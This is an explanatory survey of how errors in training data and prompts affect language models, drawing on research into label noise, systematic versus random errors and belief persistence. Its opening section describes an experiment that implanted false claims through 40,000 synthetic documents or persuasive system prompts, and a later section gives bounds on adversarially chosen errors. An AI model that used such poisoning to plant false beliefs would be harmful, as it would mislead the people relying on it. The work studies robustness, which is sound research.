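# How errors in training data and errors in prompts affect the reasoning of learned models

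## Two ways an error can reach a model's answer

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. The best-known learned models are the language models behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then answer questions that people type. Both the text and the questions contain mistakes. A training error is a mistake in the data the model learns from. A prompt error is a mistake in the text a finished model receives when it answers, such as a false statement in the question. Researchers have inserted known errors at both points to measure the effect on the model's answers.

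In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both routes with 24 false claims, running most of the tests on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For the prompt route, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the user's question) and kept the most effective one. For the training route, they generated 40,000 documents, including mock academic papers, news articles and textbooks, all written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model further on the mixture. They then set tasks that involve the claim only indirectly: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

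The false claims spread into such tasks by either route, except for some that flatly contradicted basic science. The two routes differed when the claims were challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often returned to the true answer. The model with the extra training mostly did not, although it was more likely to abandon claims as implausible as an inverse cube law of gravity. In one run with a different model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice but still ended at 450°F.

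A plausible reason is that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights without help. The prompted model's stored knowledge still favours 350°F, so the model can return to that answer when challenged. After training on the false documents, the stored knowledge itself contains the error.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell which route an error took. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots described an invented condition, bixonimania, as a real cause of sore and itchy eyes. A chatbot could learn such a false claim in training, or a web search could add it to the prompt, and the reply would look the same in either case.

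### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The idea behind "garbage in, garbage out" is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote in 1864 that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether right answers would come out if wrong figures went in. He could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. The slogan itself dates from the 1950s, and the earliest printed use that Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) gives is an Indiana newspaper article of 10 November 1957 about Army mathematicians. A programmer quoted there, William Mellin, blames sloppy programming rather than bad data, and adds that the machine cannot correct the mistakes because it "can't think for itself". Nobody knows who coined the phrase. Many books credit an IBM instructor, George Fuechsel, but Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time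 Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces that claim to an anonymous Wikipedia edit in 2007. A book repeated the claim, and Wikipedia's editors then cited the book.

The slogan fits a fixed program well, because such a program applies the same operations to whatever figures it receives and usually has nothing to check a wrong figure against. A learned model draws on many examples, so correct examples can offset a wrong one on the same point. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) describes a model at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi that predicted first strokes and heart attacks from the uncleaned records of 588,105 patients and performed significantly better than one would expect from the traditional risk model. The model also used several thousand variables, far more than a traditional risk score uses, so its performance does not isolate the effect of errors. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile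 with the slogan in its simple form.

Pooling does not always help, though. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) notes a tension in earlier work on deep classifiers, which are neural networks that sort inputs into categories. These networks can withstand massive numbers of wrong labels but can also memorise random data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists "garbage in, garbage out" as one cause of false output, because language models reproduce factual errors from their training text.

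### How a language model is made and used

Training runs in stages, and an error has different effects in each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one openly released family of models, which trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, then a further stretch of long documents. A model lowers its prediction error by predicting whatever the text contains, including mistakes, because nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false.

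The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good responses that the model learns to imitate. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that this stage adds little raw capability and mostly shapes how the model responds. The cake experiment shows that further training can also add new content, but it used whole documents and a pretraining-style objective, which is not how developers usually fine-tune a chatbot.

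Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model tries a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts that pass more likely. Training maximises the expected reward E[R(x)], where x is a text that the model produces and R(x) is the outcome of the check. The stored answers or software tests used in the check are the answer key. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for the method: where a program can check every answer, developers don't need to train a second model to do the scoring, so they avoid that model's noise. A mistake in the answer key rewards a wrong attempt or denies reward to a right one, rather than giving the model a wrong text to imitate.

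Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The prompt is everything the model then receives, including the user's question, any system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, and documents fetched by a search. It can also include worked examples of a task, and a model can often learn the task from them with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Many models write a reasoning trace, a series of steps, before the final answer. Traces can also be training data. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from synthetic examples with long traces, and any mistake in such a trace is an error in the training data.

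### Random and systematic errors

In some experiments, the number of errors matters less than whether they are consistent with one another. Random errors differ from case to case and have no pattern that a model could learn, while systematic errors follow a consistent rule or repeat the same false claim. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created both kinds from the same Wikipedia paragraphs. In the random version, a program replaced each name with another of the same type, chosen anew each time, so "France" might become "Brazil" in one place and "Norway" in the next. In the systematic version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

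Systematic swaps are harder to detect from the text alone than random ones. If Tokyo replaces Paris throughout, a painter born in Paris is now born in Tokyo, and every other paragraph about Paris changes in the same way. If Japan also replaces France, "Paris is the capital of France" even becomes a true sentence, "Tokyo is the capital of Japan." Random swaps break this consistency by separating names that normally occur together.

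Krestnikov also describes a simple effect of counting. Suppose the training text gives each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and the wrong answer can take N forms that the model cannot tell apart in advance. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. With ten possible wrong answers, the right answer is ten times as likely as any one of them, and the model needs no preference for truth to favour it. If the error always takes the same form, N is 1 and the two answers are equally likely. If the same false answer occurs more often than the true one, the false answer becomes more likely.

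Errors in prompts can also be random or systematic. A few mistyped words are close to random error. If five search results all repeat the same false date, the error is systematic, and comparing the results with one another will not reveal it.

### Wrong answers, invalid steps and unnoticed errors

A model's answer can be wrong in several ways, and logic has terms for some of them. A premise is a claim that a question states or assumes, and from which the answer is meant to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true.

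Suppose a user writes that cakes bake at 450°F and that a certain oven goes no higher than 400°F, then asks whether the oven can bake a cake at the proper temperature. A model answers no, because 400 is less than 450. The reasoning is valid, but the answer is false because the user's first premise is false. The proper temperature is 350°F, which the oven can reach. Pryor, in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, uses an argument about a moon made of green cheese to make the general point that anyone who rejects a conclusion has to hold either that it does not follow or that at least one premise is false.

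The opposite case is a right answer reached by bad steps. *Philosophy 112*, a set of course notes, gives this example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the third does not follow from the first two, because they allow other ducks to be mammals. A check of only the final answer would pass such a reasoning trace.

Failing to notice a bad input is a separate problem. The model in the oven example could have derived its "no" and added that 450°F looks too high, or it could have pointed this out and answered from the true figure. Whether not mentioning the error counts as a failure depends on the request. If the user had written "suppose that cakes bake at 450°F", "no" would be the correct answer and a correction would be irrelevant.

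So the same reply can count as a success or a failure, depending on what an experiment scores. Slocum and colleagues scored whether a reply fitted the false claim better than the true one. A model that reasons perfectly from 450°F does badly on that measure, as it should, because they wanted to know what the model treats as true. The same reply would get full marks on a test of deduction. A drop in accuracy after someone inserts an error therefore does not by itself show that the model reasons worse.

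### Why the two routes are hard to compare

It is hard to say whether an error in training or an error in the prompt does more harm, partly because the two are hard to measure in the same units. One per cent of the Olmo 3 pretraining text is 59 billion tokens, or about 118 million documents of the length that Slocum and colleagues generated. A prompt error may be a single sentence, which could be half of a short question or a tiny fraction of a long report.

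The error rate in training data depends on which data is counted in the total. Slocum and colleagues found that the false claims typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Their main runs used 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens. Those documents were half of the fine-tuning mix, but they would be only three to four parts per million of a pretraining corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Both figures are correct, but they suggest very different conclusions about how fragile a model is. The second figure also doesn't show that the same documents would have the same effect if scattered through pretraining, because the model saw them at the end, when it had already learned most of what it knew. The comparison at the start of this section is a fair test of the two methods, but it doesn't match the amounts of text, since the prompt that held up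 less well under challenge was a single text.

The two kinds of error also differ in reach and duration. A training error is present for every user of the model until someone retrains or replaces it. A prompt error normally affects one conversation, and deleting the mistaken sentence removes it. System prompts fall in between, because a company can use the same one for all its customers. An error that lowers accuracy by ten points in one conversation may matter less than one that lowers it by a single point in every conversation, and accuracy scores alone are not enough to determine which matters more.

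Within a single experiment there is a usable measure. Sensitivity is how far performance falls for a given amount of added error, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, compute it by fitting a straight line:

f = β₀ + β₁P

Here P is the share of examples with wrong labels, from 0 to 1, and f is the model's score. β₀ is the score the line predicts with no errors, and the slope β₁ is the sensitivity. The slope is normally negative, and the further it is from zero, the more sensitive the model. To measure both sensitivities in the same units, the researchers gave a model the same 16 labelled examples either as fine-tuning data or as part of the prompt. For GPT2-Large, a small model by present standards, the slope was −0.174 with fine-tuning and −0.094 with the prompt. Mislabelling another quarter of the examples therefore lowered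 the score by about 4.4 points out of 100 with fine-tuning and 2.4 with the prompt.

A slope can mislead without the starting and final scores. In the same experiment, the fine-tuned model fell from 47.1 points with clean labels to 28.9 when every label was wrong, while the prompted model fell from 37.9 to almost the same final score, 29.4. Fine-tuning was more sensitive largely because it had gained more from the correct labels. A straight line also doesn't show how the rate of decline changed. Over the last quarter of added errors, the prompted model lost only 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model lost 3.3.

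## Random errors in training labels and text

Suppose five people independently label the same photograph as "cat" or "not a cat", and each of them is wrong 30% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

More labels help further. A majority of 11 people is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But if everyone copies the first person, the majority is right only as often as that person, 70% of the time, however many labels there are.

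Averaging also works only if the right answer is the most common one. With two options, each label must be right more than half the time. With more options, a smaller share can be enough, as in Krestnikov's count of right and wrong answers.

A training set rarely contains the same example many times with separate labels, but a model can combine what it learns from similar examples. If one cat photograph in ten has a random wrong label, the other nine still push the model's weights in a common direction. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. Around the same time, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks can also memorise entirely random labels, so their tolerance of wrong labels does not come from an inability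 to fit them.

### What errors cost in theory

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 how much extra data random errors cost in a simple setting. A learner has to find the correct yes/no rule among N candidates. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and chance flips each label with the same probability η, which is below one half and does not depend on the example. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error rate below ε if the number of examples m satisfies

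m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The factor (1 − 2η)² comes from comparing two rules. The correct rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which are a share η of the total. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases disagrees with a share η + ε(1 − 2η) of the labels. The gap between them is ε(1 − 2η), and detecting a gap of size g takes roughly 1/g² examples. With 40% of labels flipped, the gap is a fifth of its size with clean labels, so the learner needs 25 times as much data. It needs about 1.6 times as much with 10% flipped and 2,500 times as much with 49% flipped.

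Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied errors that an adversary chooses. With probability β, the adversary replaces an example and its label with anything it likes. No learner can then guarantee an error rate of ε unless β is below ε/(1 + ε). Suppose two rules disagree only on a share ε of cases. Unaltered examples of those cases arrive at a rate of ε(1 − β). If the adversary uses every replacement to show the same cases with the opposite label, the two labels become equally common when β = ε(1 − β), or β = ε/(1 + ε), and no amount of data can show which rule is correct.

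For a target error of 1%, the limit on deliberately chosen errors is just under 1% of examples. Chosen errors in 1% of the examples can therefore make the target unreachable, while random flips in 40% of the labels only make learning harder. Real mistakes are usually more harmful than the first theorem assumes, because people mislabel hard cases more often than easy ones, but they are rarely chosen to do as much damage as the second theorem allows.

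### Half the targets wrong

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Liu Peng and Yaochu Jin tested how random errors affect three kinds of model. They added wrong training targets equal to 10% to 100% of the number of correct ones, so at most half of all targets were wrong. In most runs they also trained for longer, so that every model received as many correct targets as a model trained on clean data.

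Peng and Jin trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The wrong targets were tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Language models are usually scored by their loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. With half the targets wrong, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Peng and Jin describe language models as "remarkably resilient".

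The rise looks larger when converted to perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), which doubled from about 18 to about 36. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

Most of that doubling has a simple cause, though. A model that fits the corrupted data perfectly has to give half of its probability to random tokens, because half of its targets were random. Each correct token then gets about half the probability it would otherwise have had, which raises the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69. The measured rise was 0.72. If a share e of the targets is wrong, the same hedging adds at most −ln(1 − e). The comparison also holds in a second set of runs, in which Peng and Jin fixed the total amount of training and let wrong targets displace correct ones:

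| Share of targets wrong | Loss on clean text | Measured rise | Rise from hedging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | – | – |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The model therefore seems to have learned nearly as much about normal text as it would have from clean data. Its ranking of possible next tokens should be almost unchanged, so always choosing the top-ranked token should produce nearly normal text. Sampling tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities would produce a random token about half the time, so "resilient" is a fair description only when the top-ranked token is always chosen.

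The conditions were also favourable. The half-wrong run in the main experiment processed twice as much text as the clean run. Training did not converge at the two highest error rates with the original batch size (the amount of text used for each adjustment of the weights), so Peng and Jin doubled the batch for one and made it twelve times as large for the other. Their procedure also drew new errors for every batch, whereas a mistake on a real web page is the same on every pass. Given their training settings, the half-wrong run went through the text about 65 times, so each position had its correct target about 33 times and about 33 wrong ones scattered over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This closely resembles the example of the independent labellers.

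Finally, loss does not measure reasoning. It is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict from grammar and topic, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability with little change in loss. The GPT-2 runs included no test for this.

### Image classifiers and image generators

Peng and Jin also trained an image classifier and a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The diffusion model generated an image from a class name, and a separate classifier judged whether the image matched the name. When training the image classifier, they also tried a systematic error, in which every wrong label was the next class on the list.

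| Share of labels wrong | Classifier accuracy, random errors | Classifier accuracy, systematic errors | Generated images that match the class, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 84.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 69.9% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

To explain the differences, Peng and Jin start from the share of information that errors remove from a label. For n equally common classes and an error rate p, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, that share is

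[−(1 − p) log₂(1 − p) − p log₂ p + p log₂(n − 1)] / log₂ n

With ten classes and half the labels wrong, this is (1 + 0.5 × log₂ 9) / log₂ 10 ≈ 0.78, so the labels lose 78% of their information. With 1,000 classes and the same error rate, they lose 60%. A yes/no label that is wrong 30% of the time loses 88%, yet five of them were enough for 84% accuracy. The loss reaches 100% only when p = (n − 1)/n, which is 90% for ten classes, so some signal remains at every lower error rate.

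The formula gives 78% for both the classifier and the image generator, so it cannot explain why the classifier lost 10 points and the generator more than 50. Peng and Jin attribute the gap to how much the input reveals about the output. A photograph nearly determines its label, but many very different photographs fit the same label.

Much of the gap may come from the same hedging as in GPT-2. If half the training images labelled "cat" are not cats, a generator that reproduces its training data perfectly will draw a cat half the time. The generator trained on clean labels scored 94%, so the expected score is about 47%, not far above the measured 41%. The images remained about as realistic as before. A classifier gives only its most probable label, and the right label can remain the most probable after losing half its probability. If so, both models learned the corrupted data fairly accurately,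 but the classifier's output doesn't show the errors it learned.

Peng and Jin tested their explanation directly on two text tasks, using flawed targets written by a partly trained model. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation, where the inputs are short, and by 17.9% for summarising news articles, where they are long. The larger rise for short inputs fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in much more than input length.

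The systematic errors did little more harm than random ones until they reached half of the labels, when accuracy collapsed. Krestnikov's count applies here too: when 33% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still twice as common as the single wrong one, and at 50% the two are equally common.

The amount of data also seems to matter. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger classifier scored 73.8% with clean labels and 74.8% with half the labels wrong. The higher score came from extra training, and with training held fixed, the score fell to 71.1%. On a 100-class subset, accuracy dropped from 64.5% to 45.9%. Peng and Jin attribute the smaller drop on the full dataset to its larger number of correct labels, but the full dataset also has more classes, and they did not separate the two effects.

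### Wrong tokens as context

In the GPT-2 experiment, the wrong tokens were used only as targets, and the text that the model read before each prediction stayed clean. In ordinary pretraining, a wrong word is both a target and part of the context for later predictions. If "The cat drank the milk and fell asleep" becomes "The cat drank the paint and fell asleep", the model learns to predict "paint" after "drank the" and "and fell asleep" after "paint".

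In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by putting the same wrong tokens into the targets only, the context only, or both. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text of a larger GPT-2, either with random tokens or with ones that another language model had picked to fit the preceding words.

The plausible tokens did less damage than the random ones as targets, more as context, and about the same when both effects were combined. The pattern also held for two other families of models and at a lower error rate of 3%. Random tokens may do less damage as context because they stand out from the surrounding text, so a model can learn to give them little weight. Human mistakes are usually plausible, so tests that use random tokens probably miss part of the harm these mistakes do, especially if the tests corrupt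 only the targets.

Noise does far less damage when it comes in separate blocks. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed whole sequences of random tokens into GPT-2's training text to imitate gibberish from broken web pages. When gibberish made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by about 1%. In Peng and Jin's fixed-training runs, making 23% of the targets wrong raised it by about 10%. The difference makes sense if hedging causes most of the rise. A model can detect gibberish from the preceding tokens, so it does not need to reserve any probability for random tokens in normal text. Ru and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a small enough share of noise leaves the best model for clean text unchanged if clean and noisy text never begin the same way.

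They also compared loss with accuracy on four text-classification tasks. With a simple classifier on top of the language model, average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. Another model, trained on noise from a narrow range of tokens, had a lower loss than the model trained with 5% ordinary noise, but its accuracy was also lower, at 69.8% compared with 71.1%. The drop disappeared with a more flexible classifier, so this is weak evidence that noise harms such tasks, but it does show that a lower loss need not mean higher accuracy.

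### Errors that build up over a chain of steps

Random errors average out over many examples of the same thing, but they can accumulate in a reasoning trace because each step uses the one before it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the toy task of multiplying d numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the answer, and others listed the running product after every number.

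They added noise in two ways. In one, only the final answer had the wrong sign, with probability η. In the other, each step could flip with probability η, and the next step continued from the flipped value. Two flips cancel, so the final answer of a noisy chain is right with probability

½ [1 + (1 − 2η)^d]

The quantity 1 − 2η from Angluin and Laird's theorem appears here raised to the power of the number of steps. For 50 numbers, the final answer is right 68% of the time if the error rate is 1% per step, and no better than a coin toss if it is 10% per step. If errors affected only the final answer, a 10% error rate would leave it right 90% of the time.

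The experiments matched the calculation. Noise in the final answer made little difference, but noise of 10% in every step left the pretrained models' sampled answers no better than guessing. Each step in the noisy training chains still followed correctly from the previous one 90% of the time, so the data still contained the rule for a single step. Tsilivis and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning with correct rewards could still produce models that solved the task, though it needed somewhat more training and worked only with some settings. This finding does not extend to rewards based on a wrong answer key.

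This task is close to a worst case because any single flip changes the final answer. In ordinary reasoning, some mistakes don't affect the conclusion, and later steps can catch others. Still, the calculation shows how a training set could have a low error rate per token but contain few long solutions that are fully correct.

### Failed training runs and attempts to make pretraining more tolerant

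Random noise can also make a training run fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, with 20 runs for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its previous best and stayed there. None of the runs on clean text diverged. Noise made divergence more likely, especially in models with many layers. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with 5% noise.

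Noise drawn from only five tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from the full vocabulary, which may be why Ru and colleagues saw none. Real noise often has a small vocabulary, as in long strings of digits and letters. The models lacked a normalisation step inside the attention layers that is known to improve stability, so the exact failure rates may not carry over to models that use it.

Filters used to clean training data miss some errors and remove some good text. A developer who knows which tokens are wrong could instead leave them out of the training targets. Yuan and colleagues tried this with their plausible replacements, but it did not reduce the damage because the wrong tokens were still in the model's context. Keeping the tokens but marking each one as unreliable reduced the damage by about 40%. Yuan and colleagues knew which tokens to mark because they had inserted the errors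 themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the errors in real text.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model on sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights, then pretrained it on web text in which random tokens had replaced some of the sequences. A recurrent network produces each token from a running internal state, so its output contains long-range patterns even though it looks like noise. With 15% noise in the web text, a billion-weight model given this initial training needed 49% less web text to reach the final loss of a model without it. Initial training on purely random sequences, or on sequences that copied only the short-range statistics of the networks' output, gave little benefit.

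The model learned to ignore noise during pretraining. At first, its attention between noisy tokens was higher than an ordinary model's, but it then fell while the ordinary model's rose.

The method also helped on clean text, so only part of the gain comes from tolerance to noise. In the smaller model, which has 160 million weights, it lowered the loss by 0.024 with no noise and by 0.057 with 50% noise. In the larger model, accuracy on a test of physical common sense rose by only 1.6 points with 15% noise and 1.5 points with none. The benefit may also shrink with longer training. When Guo and colleagues doubled the smaller model's pretraining, the reduction in loss at 50% noise fell to 0.031. Their larger model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's pretraining text, so the 49% saving may not hold in a full-length run.

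## Training texts that give both a right and a wrong answer

Many real mistakes give the model a rival to the correct answer, unlike a random token in the middle of a web page. For example, one page gets a sum right and another gets the same sum wrong, and nothing in the text marks which is correct. Krestnikov built this situation artificially to see which answer a model would favour.

The training texts were worked mathematics problems of four kinds: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, linear equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A program generated the mistakes. In one condition, they were random. In the systematic condition, all wrong solutions to one kind of problem followed the same false rule, such as a × b = a × (b − 1), which turns 10 × 5 into 40. The models used GPT-2's design, read the text one character at a time,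 and ranged from 3.5 million to 86 million weights. Krestnikov trained them from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics, and tested them on new problems.

### Winning a comparison without preferring the truth

Counting how often a model gives a correct solution to a new problem a higher probability than a wrong one is biased toward the correct solution when the wrong answer can vary. Suppose half the answers in the training texts are right and the other half are split equally among four wrong forms. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 12.5%. It ranks the correct solution higher in every comparison, even though half of the answers it generates will be wrong.

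A fairer measure sets the right answer r against all N possible wrong answers together:

share = p(r) / [p(r) + p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(w_N)]

Copying gives a share of exactly 0.5, whatever N is. Krestnikov could calculate this because a program had made the mistakes, so it was possible to list every wrong solution the program could have produced. The choice of measure matters a great deal:

| Measure | Pure copying, four wrong forms | 86-million-weight model, random errors |
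|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 100% | 87.4% |
| Share against one wrong answer | 80% | 77.6% |
| Share against all wrong answers | 50% | 59.0% |

The middle column is only an illustration, because the number of wrong forms varied between problems. But it shows that a model could reach 87.4% or 77.6% without preferring correct solutions. Only the last row is evidence of such a preference. Its figure corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the correct solution, and a second, independently generated set of texts gave almost the same result, 59.4%.

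Comparisons with single wrong answers still matter in practice. Someone who always takes the model's most probable answer will get the right one in the four-form example, for the same reason that random errors average out over many labels. With a systematic error, they will get it only about half the time. Solutions written by the 86-million-weight models fit this account. After training with random errors, 70.4% of their factoring solutions were correct, compared with 38.3% after training with systematic errors. For derivatives the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%, and for equations 61.0% and 45.7%.

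Even when the errors were random, none of the generated solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems was correct. In earlier comparisons, models of this size had favoured the correct arithmetic solution over one wrong alternative 99% of the time, so recognising a correct solution in such a pair is evidently much easier than writing one.

### Small models and consistent rules

The main set of texts produced no preference for the correct solution in models with fewer than 86 million weights. The gaps Krestnikov gives between the two kinds of measure put these models' shares below an even 50%, at about 12% for the smallest, 22% at 12 million weights and 36% at 26 million. A likely reason is that a model too weak to solve the problem spreads its probability over many possible solutions, only one of which is correct, so it scores far below 50% without favouring falsehood. The same weakness could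 be lowering the largest model's 59.0%, so its true preference may be somewhat stronger.

With systematic errors, the share of the correct solution was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. It was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so longer solutions tend to be less probable. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

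When one answer was more common than the other, the models favoured the more common one. Krestnikov also made texts in which some problems had correct solutions and others had systematically wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 47.2% of comparisons. This fell to 27.8% when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and to 9.6% when 80% were wrong. Simple comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

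In one exception, the models favoured the correct solution even though the false rule was as consistent as the others. So consistency does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as a true one.

### False rules that the model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were while scoring the same list of false solutions. For each problem, a selector chose one of several false rules to produce the wrong solution, either unpredictably or in a way the model could learn to predict from the problem. The models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights.

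The correct solution had about 55% of the probability with the unpredictable selector and about 43% with the learnable one. In the second case, it was still more probable than the false solution the selector had picked, and it fell below half only because the other false solutions had some probability.

This is better evidence than the comparison of random with systematic errors, because the number of false solutions stays the same when their predictability changes. But pure copying would give 50% in both versions, and Krestnikov could not establish why the share fell below that. The two sets of training texts also differed in other ways. The models with more than a billion weights had processed less than half of their training text, so longer training might change the result.

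### The withdrawn explanation

The first version of the paper proposed that data compression explains the models' apparent preference for truth. A language model can be used to compress text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a lower loss stores the text in less space. A few rules are enough to produce every correct answer in arithmetic, whereas each random mistake has to be stored separately. Training should therefore favour the correct rules over random mistakes, but not over a false rule that is just as short.

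To test this, Krestnikov gave each kind of problem a pool of false rules and drew one at random for each wrong solution. More rules should make the errors harder to compress. The results for the smallest model seemed to support the idea, as the correct solution won 46.6% of comparisons with one false rule, 77.6% with two, and 88.3% with ten.

Copying explains these results just as well. With two false rules, each wrong answer appears half as often as the right one, so a model that copies its training text would favor the right answer in every comparison. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share did not rise as the number of rules grew. A second experiment varied how long a description the false rules needed. Again the comparisons improved, but the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed flat or fell. Krestnikov now treats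 both results as evidence against the earlier interpretation and keeps compression only as the idea that motivated the work. Compression may still be part of the explanation, but these experiments do not measure its effect.

Other early results depended on the same comparisons. The smallest model had seemed to prefer correct solutions even when 90% of the solutions in its training text were randomly wrong. But if those errors take more than nine equally common forms, each form is rarer than the correct answer, so copying the most common answer would again give the correct one every time.

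A weaker version of that claim does hold up. Krestnikov trained 86-million-weight models on texts that gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four randomly wrong ones, then measured the full share:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from copying | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first measured share is below 59.0% because this test used a less strict selection of problems. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the model put most of its probability on wrong answers, but it still gave the correct solution nearly twice the share expected from copying. Part of this gain comes from differences in length. Among solutions of similar length, the measured share in the last row was 31.4%. Each row had only two training runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

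### Checks written into the training text

A false rule can be consistent with itself and still conflict with other information in the text. Krestnikov first tested this by adding observations, so a false solution might predict 40 items and then report a count of 50. The observations made almost no difference to the models' preference. Under the false multiplication rule, the result is always too small by exactly the first number, so the models can learn the mismatch as another regular pattern.

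Checks that gave irregular results worked better. In these texts, each solution continued with a second calculation, such as undoing every step of the arithmetic or substituting the answer back into the equation. The check came out exactly if the solution was correct and otherwise left a discrepancy that depended on the numbers in the problem. The smallest model favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons with the check, but in only 44.3% without it.

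Checking the answer by reversing the arithmetic gave 95.8%, while a check on tangent lines gave 34.8%, because that method is approximate and leaves a small discrepancy even when the solution is correct. The average was lower in larger models, at 64.2% with 12 million weights and 60.5% with 86 million, but Krestnikov warns against reading this as a trend, since the full share was never measured for these texts. The check may work by turning one false answer into many, because a model that cannot calculate the discrepancy has to spread its probability over many possible values.

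### The same test on Wikipedia text

Right and wrong answers are unusually easy to tell apart in mathematics, and the main experiments gave them equal weight, which is rare in real text. The version that swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs is closer to ordinary writing, though it also used equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs. With systematic swaps, the models again showed no preference for the truth, favouring the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, depending on their size.

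With random swaps, the models favoured the true paragraph about 70% of the time. A model that only copied its training texts would score close to 100%, because each paragraph has so many possible false versions, so the 70% does not show a preference for the truth.

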